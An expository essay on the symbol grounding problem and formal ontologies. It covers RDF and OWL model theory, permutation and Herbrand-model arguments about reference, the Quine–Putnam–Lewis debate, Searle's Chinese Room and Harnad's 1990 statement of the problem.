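# The Symbol Grounding Problem and the Meaning of Formal Ontologies

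## What an ontology is and what its formal semantics says

The symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990, is how the symbols in a formal system could come to stand for things in the world by some means other than more symbols. It bears on formal ontologies, which people build to organise data so that computers can reason about it. An ontology in this sense (as opposed to the branch of philosophy) is a set of terms for the classes, relations and individuals of a subject, together with statements about them in a logical language. A program with a very small ontology might take the statement "Felix is a cat" and infer "Felix is an animal". The inference is correct, but the question is whether anything in the program or the ontology connects the term "cat" to cats.

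### What ontologies are for

An ontology gives separate databases a common vocabulary, with enough structure for programs to draw simple conclusions from the data. The Gene Ontology is the most widely used one in molecular biology. According to *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025), most major databases used to keep their own lists of terms for what proteins do, usually without recording how the terms were related. Around 1998, three databases, for the fruit fly, the mouse and yeast, started the Gene Ontology as a shared, structured vocabulary.

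The Gene Ontology had 39,906 terms by July 2025, each for a molecular activity, a place in the cell or a biological process (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025, *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*). Curators link these terms to gene products, mostly proteins, and call each link an annotation. Excluding those for the very general term "protein binding", 1,135,364 annotations rested on experimental evidence from more than 185,000 publications. Biologists use the annotations when an experiment returns a long list of genes. Software looks for terms that occur more often in the list than in the genome as a whole, which reduces the list to a handful of processes.

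All this depends on inference. Suppose a curator records that a protein has tyrosine kinase activity, meaning that it attaches phosphate groups to the amino acid tyrosine. The ontology states that tyrosine kinase activity is a kind of kinase activity. As the relations guide of the Gene Ontology explains, a program can then safely conclude that the protein has kinase activity, so a search for kinases will find it. This inference has the same form as the one about Felix. The guide also gives an example of a similar-looking inference that fails. Receptor tyrosine kinase activity may have the splitting of ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, as a part, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that every protein with kinase activity belongs under ATP-splitting.

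The Semantic Web is a project to do something comparable for the web at large. People would publish data in logical languages, and programs would combine the data and draw inferences from it. The project's supporters wanted search engines to retrieve pages by meaning. Legg, in *Ontologies on the Semantic Web*, gives the example of a search for "turkey", the bird. The search engines of the time matched spellings, so they returned pages about Turkey, the country, and missed pages that used the Spanish word "pavo".

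### Triples, classes and axioms

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes the languages people use to write such data. The simplest is RDF, the Resource Description Framework, which breaks information into triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object, as in "Felix – is a – cat". According to W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), to assert a triple is to claim that the relation indicated by the predicate holds between the things that the subject and the object denote. The names in a triple are mostly IRIs, identifiers in the style of web addresses. An IRI may end in a readable word such as "Cat", or in a code such as "C_001", with "cat" as a label for human readers. Some names stand for individuals, such as Felix. Others stand for classes, which have members; Felix is a member of the class of cats.

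RDF Schema, a modest extension of RDF, adds terms that have logical consequences, such as "subclass of". The Web Ontology Language (OWL) adds many more, which let an author state that two classes have no members in common, or that a class contains exactly the things that meet some condition. OWL is based on description logics, a family of logics for reasoning about classes and the relations between their members. *Reasoning with Probabilistic Logics* (2014) places these logics at the basis of the Semantic Web. The Gene Ontology is available in OWL too.

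An axiom is a statement asserted as true in an ontology. Three axioms are enough for a tiny but complete ontology: every cat is an animal, Felix is a cat, and no animal is a mineral. RDF Schema can express the first two, but the third needs OWL because RDF Schema has no term for stating that two classes share no members.

### Interpretation, model and entailment

So far the terms are only strings. Logicians give them a formal semantics through interpretations. An interpretation I starts from a set of things called the domain. It assigns one thing in the domain to each individual name, a set of those things to each class name, and a set of pairs of them to each relation name, such as "owns". I(Cat) is the set that I assigns to "Cat". A simple condition determines whether an axiom is true under I.

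| Axiom | In OWL-style notation | True under I when |
|---|---|---|
| Every cat is an animal | Cat SubClassOf Animal | I(Cat) ⊆ I(Animal): every member of the one set is in the other |
| No animal is a mineral | Animal DisjointWith Mineral | I(Animal) ∩ I(Mineral) = ∅: the sets share no member |
| Felix is a cat | Felix Type Cat | I(Felix) ∈ I(Cat): the thing is in the set |

The conditions for subclasses and membership are standard across description logics; *Uniform and Modular Sequent Systems for Description Logics* (2022) gives them in the same form. An interpretation that makes all the axioms true is a model of the ontology.

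One model is the interpretation that the ontology's author presumably had in mind, in which "Felix" refers to a particular pet and the class names refer to the sets of all cats, all animals and all minerals. Another model has the numbers 1, 2 and 3 as its domain, and assigns 1 to "Felix", {1} to "Cat", {1, 2} to "Animal" and {3} to "Mineral". It meets every condition in the table, although its domain contains no cats. W3C's *RDF Semantics* (2004), edited by the AI researcher Patrick Hayes, uses integers in its own worked example to make the same point, that the nature of the things in the domain does not affect which statements are true.

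A set of axioms entails a statement when the statement is true in every model of the axioms, the definition that *Consequence-Based Axiom Pinpointing* (2018) gives for description logics. The two conclusions about Felix follow like this:

1. Take any model I of the three axioms. Since "Felix is a cat" is true under I, the thing I(Felix) is in the set I(Cat).
2. Since "every cat is an animal" is true under I, everything in I(Cat) is in I(Animal). So I(Felix) is in I(Animal), and that is the condition for "Felix is an animal".
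3. Since "no animal is a mineral" is true under I, nothing in I(Animal) is in I(Mineral). So I(Felix) is not in I(Mineral), and "Felix is not a mineral" is true.
4. These steps relied on nothing about I except that it is a model. Both conclusions therefore hold in every model, and the axioms entail them.

For many statements, the axioms entail neither the statement nor its denial. "Some animal is not a cat" is true in the model with the numbers, where 2 is an animal and not a cat. If we shrink "Animal" to {1}, we still have a model, but the statement is false in it. Many older AI systems made the closed-world assumption, treating whatever they could not prove as false. Legg points out that nobody can make that assumption about the web, where there is always more data somewhere else.

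A program cannot check the models one by one, because there are infinitely many, so it works on the written form of the statements. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2026) lists patterns for doing this. Under one of them, if the data contain "X is a subclass of Y" and "Z is an X", the program can add "Z is a Y". Putting "Cat" for X, "Animal" for Y and "Felix" for Z gives "Felix is an animal". A program can prove that Felix is not a mineral by contradiction, starting from the assumption that something is both a cat and a mineral. That thing is an animal by the subclass axiom, but no animal is a mineral by the disjointness axiom, so no such thing can exist. Since Felix is a cat, Felix is not a mineral.

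The program never uses an interpretation. A logician uses interpretations beforehand to prove that the pattern never leads from true statements to a false one. Given that proof, the program only has to match strings.

### What the axioms rule out

Axioms restrict what their terms can stand for, even when the terms are meaningless letters. Barton, Fabry and Ethier, in *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies*, give the example of an ontology whose only axiom is "A SubClassOf B". The axiom is true if A stands for cats and B for animals, but swapping the two makes it false, because some animals are not cats. The axiom therefore excludes the swapped assignment.

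Suppose the domain has just three things. There are three choices for "Felix" and eight possible sets for each of the three class names, so without axioms there are 3 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 1,536 interpretations. The axiom that every cat is an animal leaves 648 of them. Adding that no animal is a mineral leaves 192, and adding that Felix is a cat leaves 48. (Felix can be any of the three things, and each of the other two can be a cat, an animal of another kind, a mineral, or none of these, which makes 3 × 4 × 4.) Together, the three axioms remove about 97 per cent of the interpretations. The remaining 48 differ in which thing Felix is and what else is a cat, and logicians can prove that no further axioms would reduce them to one.

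How much a set of statements excludes depends on the conditions that the semantics places on its vocabulary. Plain RDF triples, without the special conditions that RDF Schema and OWL attach to certain terms, exclude little. W3C gives a short proof that any collection of such triples is true under an interpretation in which every name, including "Felix", "Cat", "Animal" and "Mineral", denotes the same thing. OWL's condition on disjoint classes rules out this interpretation if the triples declare "Animal" and "Mineral" disjoint, because both names would denote a single class containing Felix, and a class with a member cannot be disjoint from itself.

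Hayes's 2004 text describes an assertion as a constraint on how the world might be. The more one asserts, the fewer arrangements of the world are compatible with it, though usually more than one remains however much one asserts. Barton and colleagues add that an ontology's author has certain referents in mind but cannot point at them through the page, and so writes axioms and definitions in the hope that readers will discard the unwanted interpretations.

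### Three things called semantics

Writers on ontologies use the word "semantics" for three different things, which are easily confused. One is the theory of truth conditions described above, with its interpretations and models. W3C says this theory is mainly useful as a technical way to determine when inferences preserve truth, and that it does not provide a full analysis of meaning in the broader sense.

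Another is reference, the link between a term and what it stands for. Legg follows the traditional division of the study of language into syntax, pragmatics and semantics, where semantics concerns the relation of words to objects in the external world. The semantics of "cat" would then be whatever ties the word to the animals. The RDF standard fixes the referents of a few special names, such as those for types of number and date. W3C says that what other IRIs denote is "not defined by this specification". An interpretation does assign a set of things to "Cat", but this does not settle what the term refers to, because entailment depends on what holds under every assignment that satisfies the axioms. The theory does not need to single out the assignment that gives "Cat" the set of cats.

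People also use "semantics" for what a human reader understands. Each term in the Gene Ontology has a numerical identifier, a readable name, an English definition and relations to other terms. A biologist who looks up GO:0005739 sees the name "mitochondrion" and knows what the term is about. Deleting the name and the English definition would not change the inferences a program draws, but the biologist would no longer know what the term is about. The W3C specification of RDF's semantics acknowledges that social conventions and natural-language comments contribute to what RDF means to people, but leaves them out of the formal theory.

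In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the reference of an expression from its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus. If meaning were only reference, "the morning star is the evening star" would mean the same as "the morning star is the morning star". But the second sentence is trivial, while astronomers had to discover that the first is true. Frege concluded that an expression also has a sense, which is the way it presents its referent. "The morning star" presents Venus as a bright body seen before sunrise, and "the evening star" presents it as a bright body seen after sunset.

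Two classes can likewise have the same members but different definitions. Barton and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which every vertebrate with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. An author could define one class by the heart and another by the kidney, and a reader would look for a different organ in each case. RDF preserves a trace of this difference by allowing distinct classes to have the same members, but nothing in an interpretation corresponds to the different ways of picking those members out. Barton and colleagues treat the meaning of a term as a matter of sense, which belongs to the language, and reference as a separate matter. On their view, one could know the meaning of every term in an ontology and still be unsure what the terms refer to.

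*SocialMeaning*, a page on the W3C Wiki, observes that the Semantic Web standards do not tell anyone how to know which ontologies apply to a given set of triples, and that without this knowledge nothing connects the names to the objects. The page assumes that the right ontology would supply the connection. Critics argue that no ontology could, because every link in an ontology runs from one term to another, and its formal semantics sets out what follows from those links whatever the terms stand for. In their view, nothing in the ontology connects "cat" to cats, so the term has a meaning only for people who already know what cats are.

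## 1975 to 1989: names, links and the limits of logical description

AI researchers made this criticism of their own programs early. In the 1970s many programs stored knowledge in semantic networks, which consist of nodes and labelled links between them. An IS-A link might run from the node FELIX to the node CAT, and another from CAT to ANIMAL. RDF triples are a later version of the same idea, with the predicate as the link.

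### What a link means

In *What's in a Link*, the computer scientist William Woods (1975) complained that nobody had a theory of what semantic networks meant. Suppose a programmer creates a node and links it to TELEPHONE and to BLACK. The node might stand for the concept of a black telephone, or it might represent the claim that telephones are black, which could mean all telephones or only some.

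Links that look obvious cause the same trouble. A node for John might have a HEIGHT link to "6 FEET", which names a value. To record that John is taller than 6 feet, most people would put "GREATERTHAN 6 FEET" at the end of the same link, which then points to a condition on the value instead of the value itself. To record that John is taller than Sue, the programmer needs yet another convention, such as separate nodes for John's height and Sue's height with a GREATER link between them. If someone then adds a HIT link from John to Mary, the network represents Mary as John's "hit", just as it represents 6 feet as his height. A human reader makes these distinctions without noticing, but a program needs instructions for each kind of link. In a later retrospective, *Meaning and Links*, Woods extended the point to table columns, record fields and object-oriented classes.

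Woods used "semantics" for the relation between symbols and what they denote, and thought that AI researchers used the word too loosely. Some applied it to all the inferences a program made. Others applied it to translating English into a second notation, whose own meaning they never specified. Woods also thought that philosophers' accounts of meaning were incomplete. They could derive the truth conditions of a complex sentence from those of its parts, but took for granted the truth conditions of simple sentences such as "snow is white". Woods proposed to specify these conditions with procedures for deciding whether the simple sentence is true. Because real machines can carry out procedures, he hoped to see meaning "anchored to physics".

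That is already close to a proposal for symbol grounding, but much depends on what the procedure can access. Woods's question-answering program for lunar geologists looked up chemical analyses of moon rocks in a database. Its procedures ended at figures that somebody had typed in, so they connected words to a table, and people had to supply the link between the table and the rocks.

### McDermott's renaming test

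In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott published a short polemic, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He thought programmers were fooling themselves by naming parts of a program after the abilities they hoped to give it. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a note on McDermott's phrase for such names, reproduces the best-known example, in which a researcher calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and so begs the question of whether it understands anything. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented part of understanding.

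Lisp, the usual programming language of AI at the time, has a function that generates arbitrary new names like G0034. McDermott's test was to put such names in key places in a system and see whether you still admire it. In his example, a network has an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. Replacing STATE-OF-MIND with G1073 leaves a network that records only that happiness is a G1073. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the test in the essay *Truly Part of You* and writes, "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back." Yudkowsky replaces all the names in the example, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073), which could as well be about hamburgers as about happiness.

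The cat ontology has the same problem. After renaming, its axioms are that every G1 is a G2, that no G2 is a G3, and that G4 is a G1. A program draws the same inferences as before, but a human reader loses the information that the English words carried. Researchers have since measured this kind of information in published data.

This alone does not show that the symbols mean nothing, since brains work without English names on their cells. Renaming the symbols removes the meaning that a reader supplies, so any meaning that remains must come from the symbols' structure or from their connections to something outside them. The defenders of logic hoped that structure would provide it.

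### Hayes's case for large theories

McDermott did not give up on formal notation. In *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!*, McDermott (1978) urged AI researchers to follow logicians in assigning a denotation to every symbol and working out truth conditions from those denotations. They could then check rules of inference. For example, a statement with the symbol PTRANS might be defined as true when somebody has, at some time, moved a given object to a given place. A program may soundly infer from such a statement that the object has been at that place. A programmer who wants to capture the idea that nothing moves by itself might also write the rule that if an object has been somewhere else, and nobody has ever moved it here, then it has never been here. This rule is unsound, because a vase could have started out here before somebody carried it away. The mistake is easy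 to miss until the programmer has settled what PTRANS denotes.

By this standard KRL, an elaborate representation language of the period, was "a castle in air", because nobody could say whether two of its expressions conflicted. McDermott was clear that the semantics was a tool for people who analyse a representation, and that no one was proposing to put it in a robot's head. His argument therefore gives researchers a reason to decide what their symbols denote, but does not explain how the symbols could denote anything for the robot.

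Patrick Hayes, who later edited W3C's *RDF Semantics*, expected more from logic. In "The Naive Physics Manifesto" (1979) and a second version in 1985, Hayes proposed to write down everyday knowledge of the physical world in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every", "some", "and" and "not". The theory was to be large, covering things like liquids, containers and supports, and dense, with many axioms for each term.

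Density matters because an interpretation has to satisfy all the axioms at once. "Every A is a B" fits cats and animals, but also oaks and trees. Suppose instead that A occurs in a hundred axioms, about pouring, leaking, soaking and filling, and that each of the other terms occurs in a hundred more. Very few things would fit all of these axioms, and a patient reader might work out that A is liquid. Such a theory could do fairly well on McDermott's test, since a reader could recover much of what the names conveyed from the axioms. Three axioms excluded most interpretations of the cat ontology, and the density argument relies on thousands to do the same for a much larger theory. But beyond a certain point, further axioms cannot narrow the choice.

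### Moving every referent at once

In a domain that contains a cat, a dog and a stone, every term starts with its obvious interpretation. A permutation then replaces the cat with the stone, the stone with the dog, and the dog with the cat. Every term now stands for the replacement of whatever it stood for before.

| Term | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Felix | the cat | the stone |
| Cat | {cat} | {stone} |
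| Animal | {cat, dog} | {stone, cat} |
| Mineral | {stone} | {dog} |

Every axiom is still true. "Every cat is an animal" holds because {stone} is a subset of {stone, cat}. "No animal is a mineral" holds because {stone, cat} and {dog} have no member in common. "Felix is a cat" holds because the stone is in {stone}.

The permutation also applies to relations. In the statement "Rex chases Felix", Rex is initially the dog, Felix is the cat, and "chases" applies to the pair (dog, cat). After the permutation, Rex is the cat, Felix is the stone, and "chases" applies to the pair (cat, stone), so the statement is still true. Swapping only the interpretations of "Cat" and "Animal" fails because the interpretations of the other terms stay the same.

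To prove this for any theory, let I be a model of it, and let π be a rule that gives each thing in the domain exactly one replacement and uses everything in the domain as a replacement exactly once. Define a new interpretation J by J(a) = π(I(a)) for each name a, and let J(C) contain π(x) for each x in I(C). For pairs, J applies π to both members.

1. A simple statement such as "Felix is a cat" has the same truth value under both interpretations. J(C) consists of the replacements of the members of I(C), and no two things share a replacement, so π(x) is in J(C) exactly when x is in I(C). The same reasoning covers pairs, and statements that two names denote one thing.
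2. The truth of a statement formed with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, and these have not changed.
3. A statement about everything, or about something, also keeps its truth value. As x runs through the whole domain, π(x) does too, so a condition that holds of every x under I has a counterpart that holds of every π(x) under J.

It follows from these steps that every statement in the language, however complex, is true under J exactly when it is true under I. The proof does not depend on the number of axioms, so it holds however dense they are. The replacements can also come from another domain of the same size, such as the numbers 1, 2 and 3.

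This gives an exact limit for the cat ontology. Its 48 models on three things fall into ten patterns, depending on what kinds of things the two besides Felix are. A pattern contains six models if those two are of different kinds, as with the dog and the stone, and three if they are of the same kind. Further axioms in the same four terms can eliminate nine of the patterns, but they cannot rule out one model in a pattern without ruling out the others, so at least three models always remain. Hayes's density can therefore fix the pattern, but not which things occupy the places in it.

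When the domain is infinite, a logical description may not fix even the pattern of relations among its objects. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *the incoherence of metaphysical realism* explains that, by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a first-order theory rich enough to contain arithmetic has models that differ in structure.

### A model made of names

The permuted interpretation at least had a cat in it. The French logician Jacques Herbrand's work around 1930 leads to a model with nothing in it except symbols. The result holds for theories in clausal form, in which each axiom is a list of alternatives that applies to every x. For the cat ontology the list is:

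- x is not a cat, or x is an animal;
- x is not an animal, or x is not a mineral;
- Felix is a cat.

We can take the domain to be the names that the theory can form, here just the five-letter string "Felix", and have each name denote itself. We put the string in the sets for "Cat" and "Animal" and leave the set for "Mineral" empty. All three clauses are then true, so this is a model of the ontology, even though the only member of its set for "Cat" is a word.

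The general method starts from any model I of a theory in this form. A name such as "Felix" goes into the new set for "Cat" whenever "Felix is a cat" is true in I, and the same rule applies to every other class and relation. Each clause held for everything in the old domain, including everything that had a name, so it also holds for the names themselves. A statement such as "some animal is not a cat" causes no difficulty, because logicians put it into clausal form by inventing a name, say K1, for the animal. Equality does cause difficulty, because if the theory includes "Felix = Tom", the two names are different strings and cannot simply denote themselves.

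Hayes conceded the point in a message on web identifiers that Tammet (2007) quotes. He wrote that any ontology with a model has one "made entirely of symbols", however large the ontology is, and that the only way to avoid this is some use of the names outside the formalism.

### Quine's rabbit and Putnam's cherries

Quine had already raised a similar doubt about ordinary speech in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an unknown language hears a native speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might instead stand for undetached rabbit parts, or for brief stages in a rabbit's life. Pointing will not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to decide which native expression means "the same as".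 That expression could instead be translated as "part of the same animal as", with adjustments elsewhere in the translation to match. Quine later generalised the idea with proxy functions, which assign each thing a replacement, as π does.

Further evidence can settle some of Quine's cases. One concerned Japanese phrases made up of a number word, a classifier and a noun. Quine thought the noun could be read either as a word for countable things or as a neutral word that the classifier makes countable. According to Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, other facts about Japanese settle the question by showing that the classifier groups with the number word. No such evidence could rule out a permutation, because a permutation preserves the truth of every sentence that might serve as evidence.

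Around 1980, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam strengthened the result by showing that the deviant interpretations cannot be excluded even by considering what would be true in other circumstances, for instance if the cat were somewhere else. *Meanings as Conceptual Structures* (Gärdenfors, 1995) sets out Putnam's example in full. The example replaces "cat" and "mat" in "a cat is on a mat" with two new words, cat* and mat*, whose referents vary with the circumstances.

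| Circumstances | A cat* is | A mat* is | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat* is on a mat*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | a cherry | a tree | true | true |
| A cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | a cat | a mat | true | true |
| No cat is on a mat | a cherry | a quark | false | false |

The two sentences are true in exactly the same possible circumstances, though in the actual world cats* are cherries. Putnam proved that the words of an entire language can be reinterpreted in this way without changing the truth-conditions of any sentence. He concluded that "truth-conditions for whole sentences underdetermine reference".

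Putnam then used the result against realism, the view that the world is as it is whatever anyone thinks, so that even an ideal theory might be false. An ideal theory here is one that is consistent and agrees with every observation anyone could make. Because it is consistent, it has a model. If the model has the same number of things in it as the actual world, we can pair them one to one and use the pairing to interpret the theory's terms. The theory is true of the actual world under that interpretation, so it cannot be false unless something disqualifies the interpretation. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) notes that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had made much the same argument against Bertrand Russell in 1928.

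Everything here is mathematics except the clause "if nothing disqualifies that interpretation". The theorem proves that the truth of a set of sentences, in this world or in all possible ones, does not determine what their words refer to. The claim that the words have no determinate referents needs the further premise that nothing besides the truth of the sentences constrains what they refer to. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reply to Lewis, also titled *Putnam's Paradox*, gives the example of a theory which implies that infinitely many things are water. If "water" already denotes water, and there is only a finite amount of it, the theory is false. One can count the theory as true only by assuming that "water" can still denote something else.

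Quine accepted both the premise and the conclusion that reference is indeterminate. Putnam found that conclusion unacceptable and blamed realism for it, while Lewis kept realism and rejected the premise.

### What else might fix reference

Lewis accepted that descriptions can give words their referents. A detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders gives it a referent, if one person committed them. This works because "murder" and the rest of the detective's vocabulary already refer. A problem arises when we try to introduce the whole vocabulary at once, as referring to whatever makes our total theory true, because almost any world will contain things that make it true.

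Many philosophers look to causation for the missing constraint, arguing that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not stones, cause us to use the word. Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", as the permutation illustrates. We can add to our small domain an utterance of "cat" that the cat caused, so that the relation "causes" includes the pair (cat, utterance). If we leave the utterance in place and permute the rest as before, "causes" includes (stone, utterance). "Felix causes the utterance" is still true, but "Felix" now refers to the stone.

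Lewis, following the philosopher Michael Devitt, thought this missed the point. The causal theorist requires an interpretation to fit the actual causes, not merely to make a sentence containing the word "causes" come out true. The permuted interpretation does not fit them, because the stone played no part in causing the utterance. A sceptic can then ask what gives the words of this reply their reference, and can ask the same about any answer. Lewis admitted that nobody can win a debate on those terms, but held that the causal theorist might still be right: "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another." Some of Putnam's defenders read the challenge instead as a demand for a substantial and plausible account of causation, which they doubt a realist can supply. I(Causes) may be just a set of pairs, but causation must be more than that if it is to fix reference. Lewis's distinction does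 seem enough to show that the model theory alone cannot rule out the causal reply.

Lewis preferred a constraint, taken from the philosopher G. H. Merrill, that treats natural classes as better referents. Most classes are arbitrary collections, and only a minority have boundaries that match real similarities and differences in nature. Naturalness comes in degrees. The silver things are a more natural class than the metal things, and the green things are less natural than either. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making our theory true and giving its terms natural referents. A random permutation of the real world would do badly, since it would make "animal" stand for an arbitrary mix of things such as spoons, clouds and a few cats.

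If Lewis is right, Hayes's density can still do something to fix what terms mean. Suppose there are as many dogs as cats, and we exchange them one for one, so that "cat" stands for dogs and "dog" for cats. An ontology which states only that cats and dogs are animals, and that no cat is a dog, remains true. Dogs are as natural a class as cats, so naturalness does not settle which of the two "cat" stands for. But if the ontology also states that cats and lions are felids, then after the exchange "felid" has to stand for dogs and lions, which is a less natural class. Each further axiom of this sort makes a deviant interpretation harder to construct out of natural classes. This depends on nature having such boundaries and on those boundaries helping to determine what our words mean, and no theorem establishes either. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, defended the proposal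 against the charge that Lewis had invented it just to block the argument, but concluded that it has severe limitations.

In 1987 the linguist George Lakoff concluded instead that model theory fails as a theory of meaning, since meaningless structures cannot give meaning to meaningless symbols. Abbott and Hauser reply that nobody who uses model theory in linguistics expects it to do that. Linguists take the referents of words as given and use model theory to work out the truth conditions of sentences. This is a good defence of the linguists, who study languages that people already speak, but it is less help to anyone who hoped, as Hayes did, that a formal theory would itself narrow down what its terms refer to.

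The causal reply has a similar limitation. Most people who say "cat" have met cats, but a program that reasons with "Cat SubClassOf Animal" has only received the string from an author, so any causal chain from cats to the string runs through that author. We can still say that the term refers to cats, as the word "cat" in a book does, but its reference then depends on the people who wrote it. John Searle had already argued in 1980, with the Chinese Room thought experiment, that following rules for symbols would not give a computer an understanding of its own.

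## 1990: Harnad states the symbol grounding problem

### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. People will say that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give answers like this because they contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "strong AI" for the view that such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand it.

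Searle imagined being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script (background knowledge about restaurants), a story and some questions. Searle follows the rules and hands back more characters, which the people outside call answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody can distinguish these answers from a native speaker's, yet Searle does not understand a word of the story. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

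Many AI researchers answered that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. An opponent can say that Searle's head now contains a second system, which does understand it. Searle thought this absurd, since the second system would have only rules for symbols, such as following "squiggle squiggle" with "squoggle squoggle".

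Harnad edited *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that published Searle's paper with twenty-seven commentaries, and at first thought little of the argument. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, later restated it as an argument against computationalism, the theory that mental states are just computational states:

1. If computationalism is true, understanding Chinese is nothing more than running the right program.
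2. It makes no difference what hardware runs a program. So if one thing understands Chinese because it runs the program, everything that runs the program understands Chinese.
3. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
4. So nothing understands Chinese merely because it runs the program.

Harnad admitted that this was not a proof, because one can always speculate about a second mind in Searle's head, but he thought it was the most plausible conclusion from what we know. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle relied on two claims, that brains cause minds and that syntax is not enough for semantics. Harnad accepted the claim about syntax but did not think it obliged anyone to study brains. He also thought Searle was wrong to dismiss the Turing Test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in what it can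 do, and to suggest that computation plays no part in thought. Searle's argument works only because he can carry out every step of a program himself. If a system also needs a physical device that responds to light, Searle cannot be the whole system, so the argument does not apply. Harnad proposed a hybrid system of this kind.

### What counts as a symbol system

Before criticising symbol systems in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) defined them by eight conditions. He drew these from the theory of computation and from the work of cognitive scientists who believed that the mind is a symbol system. An ontology combined with a reasoner, a program that draws inferences from the ontology's axioms, meets all eight.

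| Harnad's condition | The cat ontology with a reasoner |
|---|---|
| 1. There are arbitrary physical tokens | The computer stores strings such as "Cat" and "Felix"; "G1" and "G4" would do as well |
| 2. Explicit rules govern the tokens | "If X is a subclass of Y and Z is an X, add: Z is a Y" |
| 3. The rules also consist of tokens | The computer stores the rule as code |
| 4. Only the shapes of the tokens matter | The reasoner checks that "Cat" in one statement matches "Cat" in another |
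| 5. The rules combine and recombine tokens | The reasoner takes "Felix" from one statement and "Animal" from another to make "Felix is an animal" |
| 6. Some tokens are primitive | "Felix", "Cat", "SubClassOf" |
| 7. Some tokens form composite strings | "Cat SubClassOf Animal" |
| 8. One can systematically assign meanings to the whole system | Under the intended interpretation the axioms are true, and the rules never lead from true statements to a false one |

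A thermostat does not meet the conditions. It turns the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above it, so one could describe it as following a rule, but the rule is not written down anywhere in the thermostat and has no parts to recombine. According to Harnad, neural networks do not meet them either, because their patterns of connections do not combine according to a syntax that can be interpreted systematically.

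In *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem*, Johnston and Williams sorted systems into six classes by how far people can interpret their representations. They put Semantic Web systems based on RDF in the narrowest class, along with ordinary databases, because each symbol in them is supposed to have one meaning that does not depend on context. This classification concerns the meaning people can assign to an IRI, but the axioms do not select that meaning from the alternatives, as the permutation argument showed.

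The eighth condition requires every symbol system to be interpretable. Harnad asked whether the interpretation belongs to the system itself. He called meaning intrinsic if it belongs to the system, as with the meanings of our own thoughts, and parasitic if it depends on the people who interpret the symbols, as with the words in a book. The meaning of "Cat" in an ontology is parasitic.

Harnad's problem differs from the indeterminacy that troubled Quine and Putnam, though the two are easy to confuse. The cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater took the grounding problem to be that someone outside a system can reinterpret its basic symbols arbitrarily. Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, answered that the problem would remain even if one could prove that a system had only one possible interpretation, because that interpretation would still come from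 the mind of the interpreter. So if Hayes had found axioms dense enough to exclude every reading of "liquid" except the right one, Harnad's argument would still have applied to his theory, though Putnam's would not.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad illustrated the problem with a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. In the easier version, you have to learn Chinese as a second language from the dictionary alone. You look up the word for "zebra" and find the characters for "striped" and "horse". You look those up and find more characters, a cycle Harnad called a merry-go-round.

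Harnad thought this task difficult but perhaps not impossible, since scholars have deciphered ancient languages from little more than texts. They count how often words occur and guess what people of that culture were likely to write about. But they already have a language to translate into, and they know what the world is like. The essay *syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* describes a hypothetical encyclopaedia, detailed but almost useless on its own because it is written in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. Given a short text in both Linear A and English, a reader could translate the whole encyclopaedia, but only if they knew English.

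In the harder version, you have to learn Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary, with no other words into which you could translate the characters. Harnad thought this was impossible. A purely symbolic program is in a similar position because it has only symbols, whereas a human translator can stop looking up definitions at any word whose equivalent they already know. The symbol grounding problem proper is how such a program could connect its symbols to anything other than more symbols.

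It is easy to see why additional definitions do not help. A dictionary has finitely many words. If we look up a word, then a word in its definition, and continue like this, we must eventually either return to a word we have already seen or reach one that has no definition. In a dictionary that defines every word it uses, we always end up going in a circle. An ontology usually avoids circles by leaving some terms primitive, so there the search does stop, but it stops at a string such as "Animal" about which there is nothing further to look up. New definitions make the route longer without changing how it can end. Harnad notes that access to all of Chinese literature, and to every program written in Chinese, would not help the learner either. (Researchers have since counted how many words a learner would need to know already in order to get the rest from definitions.)

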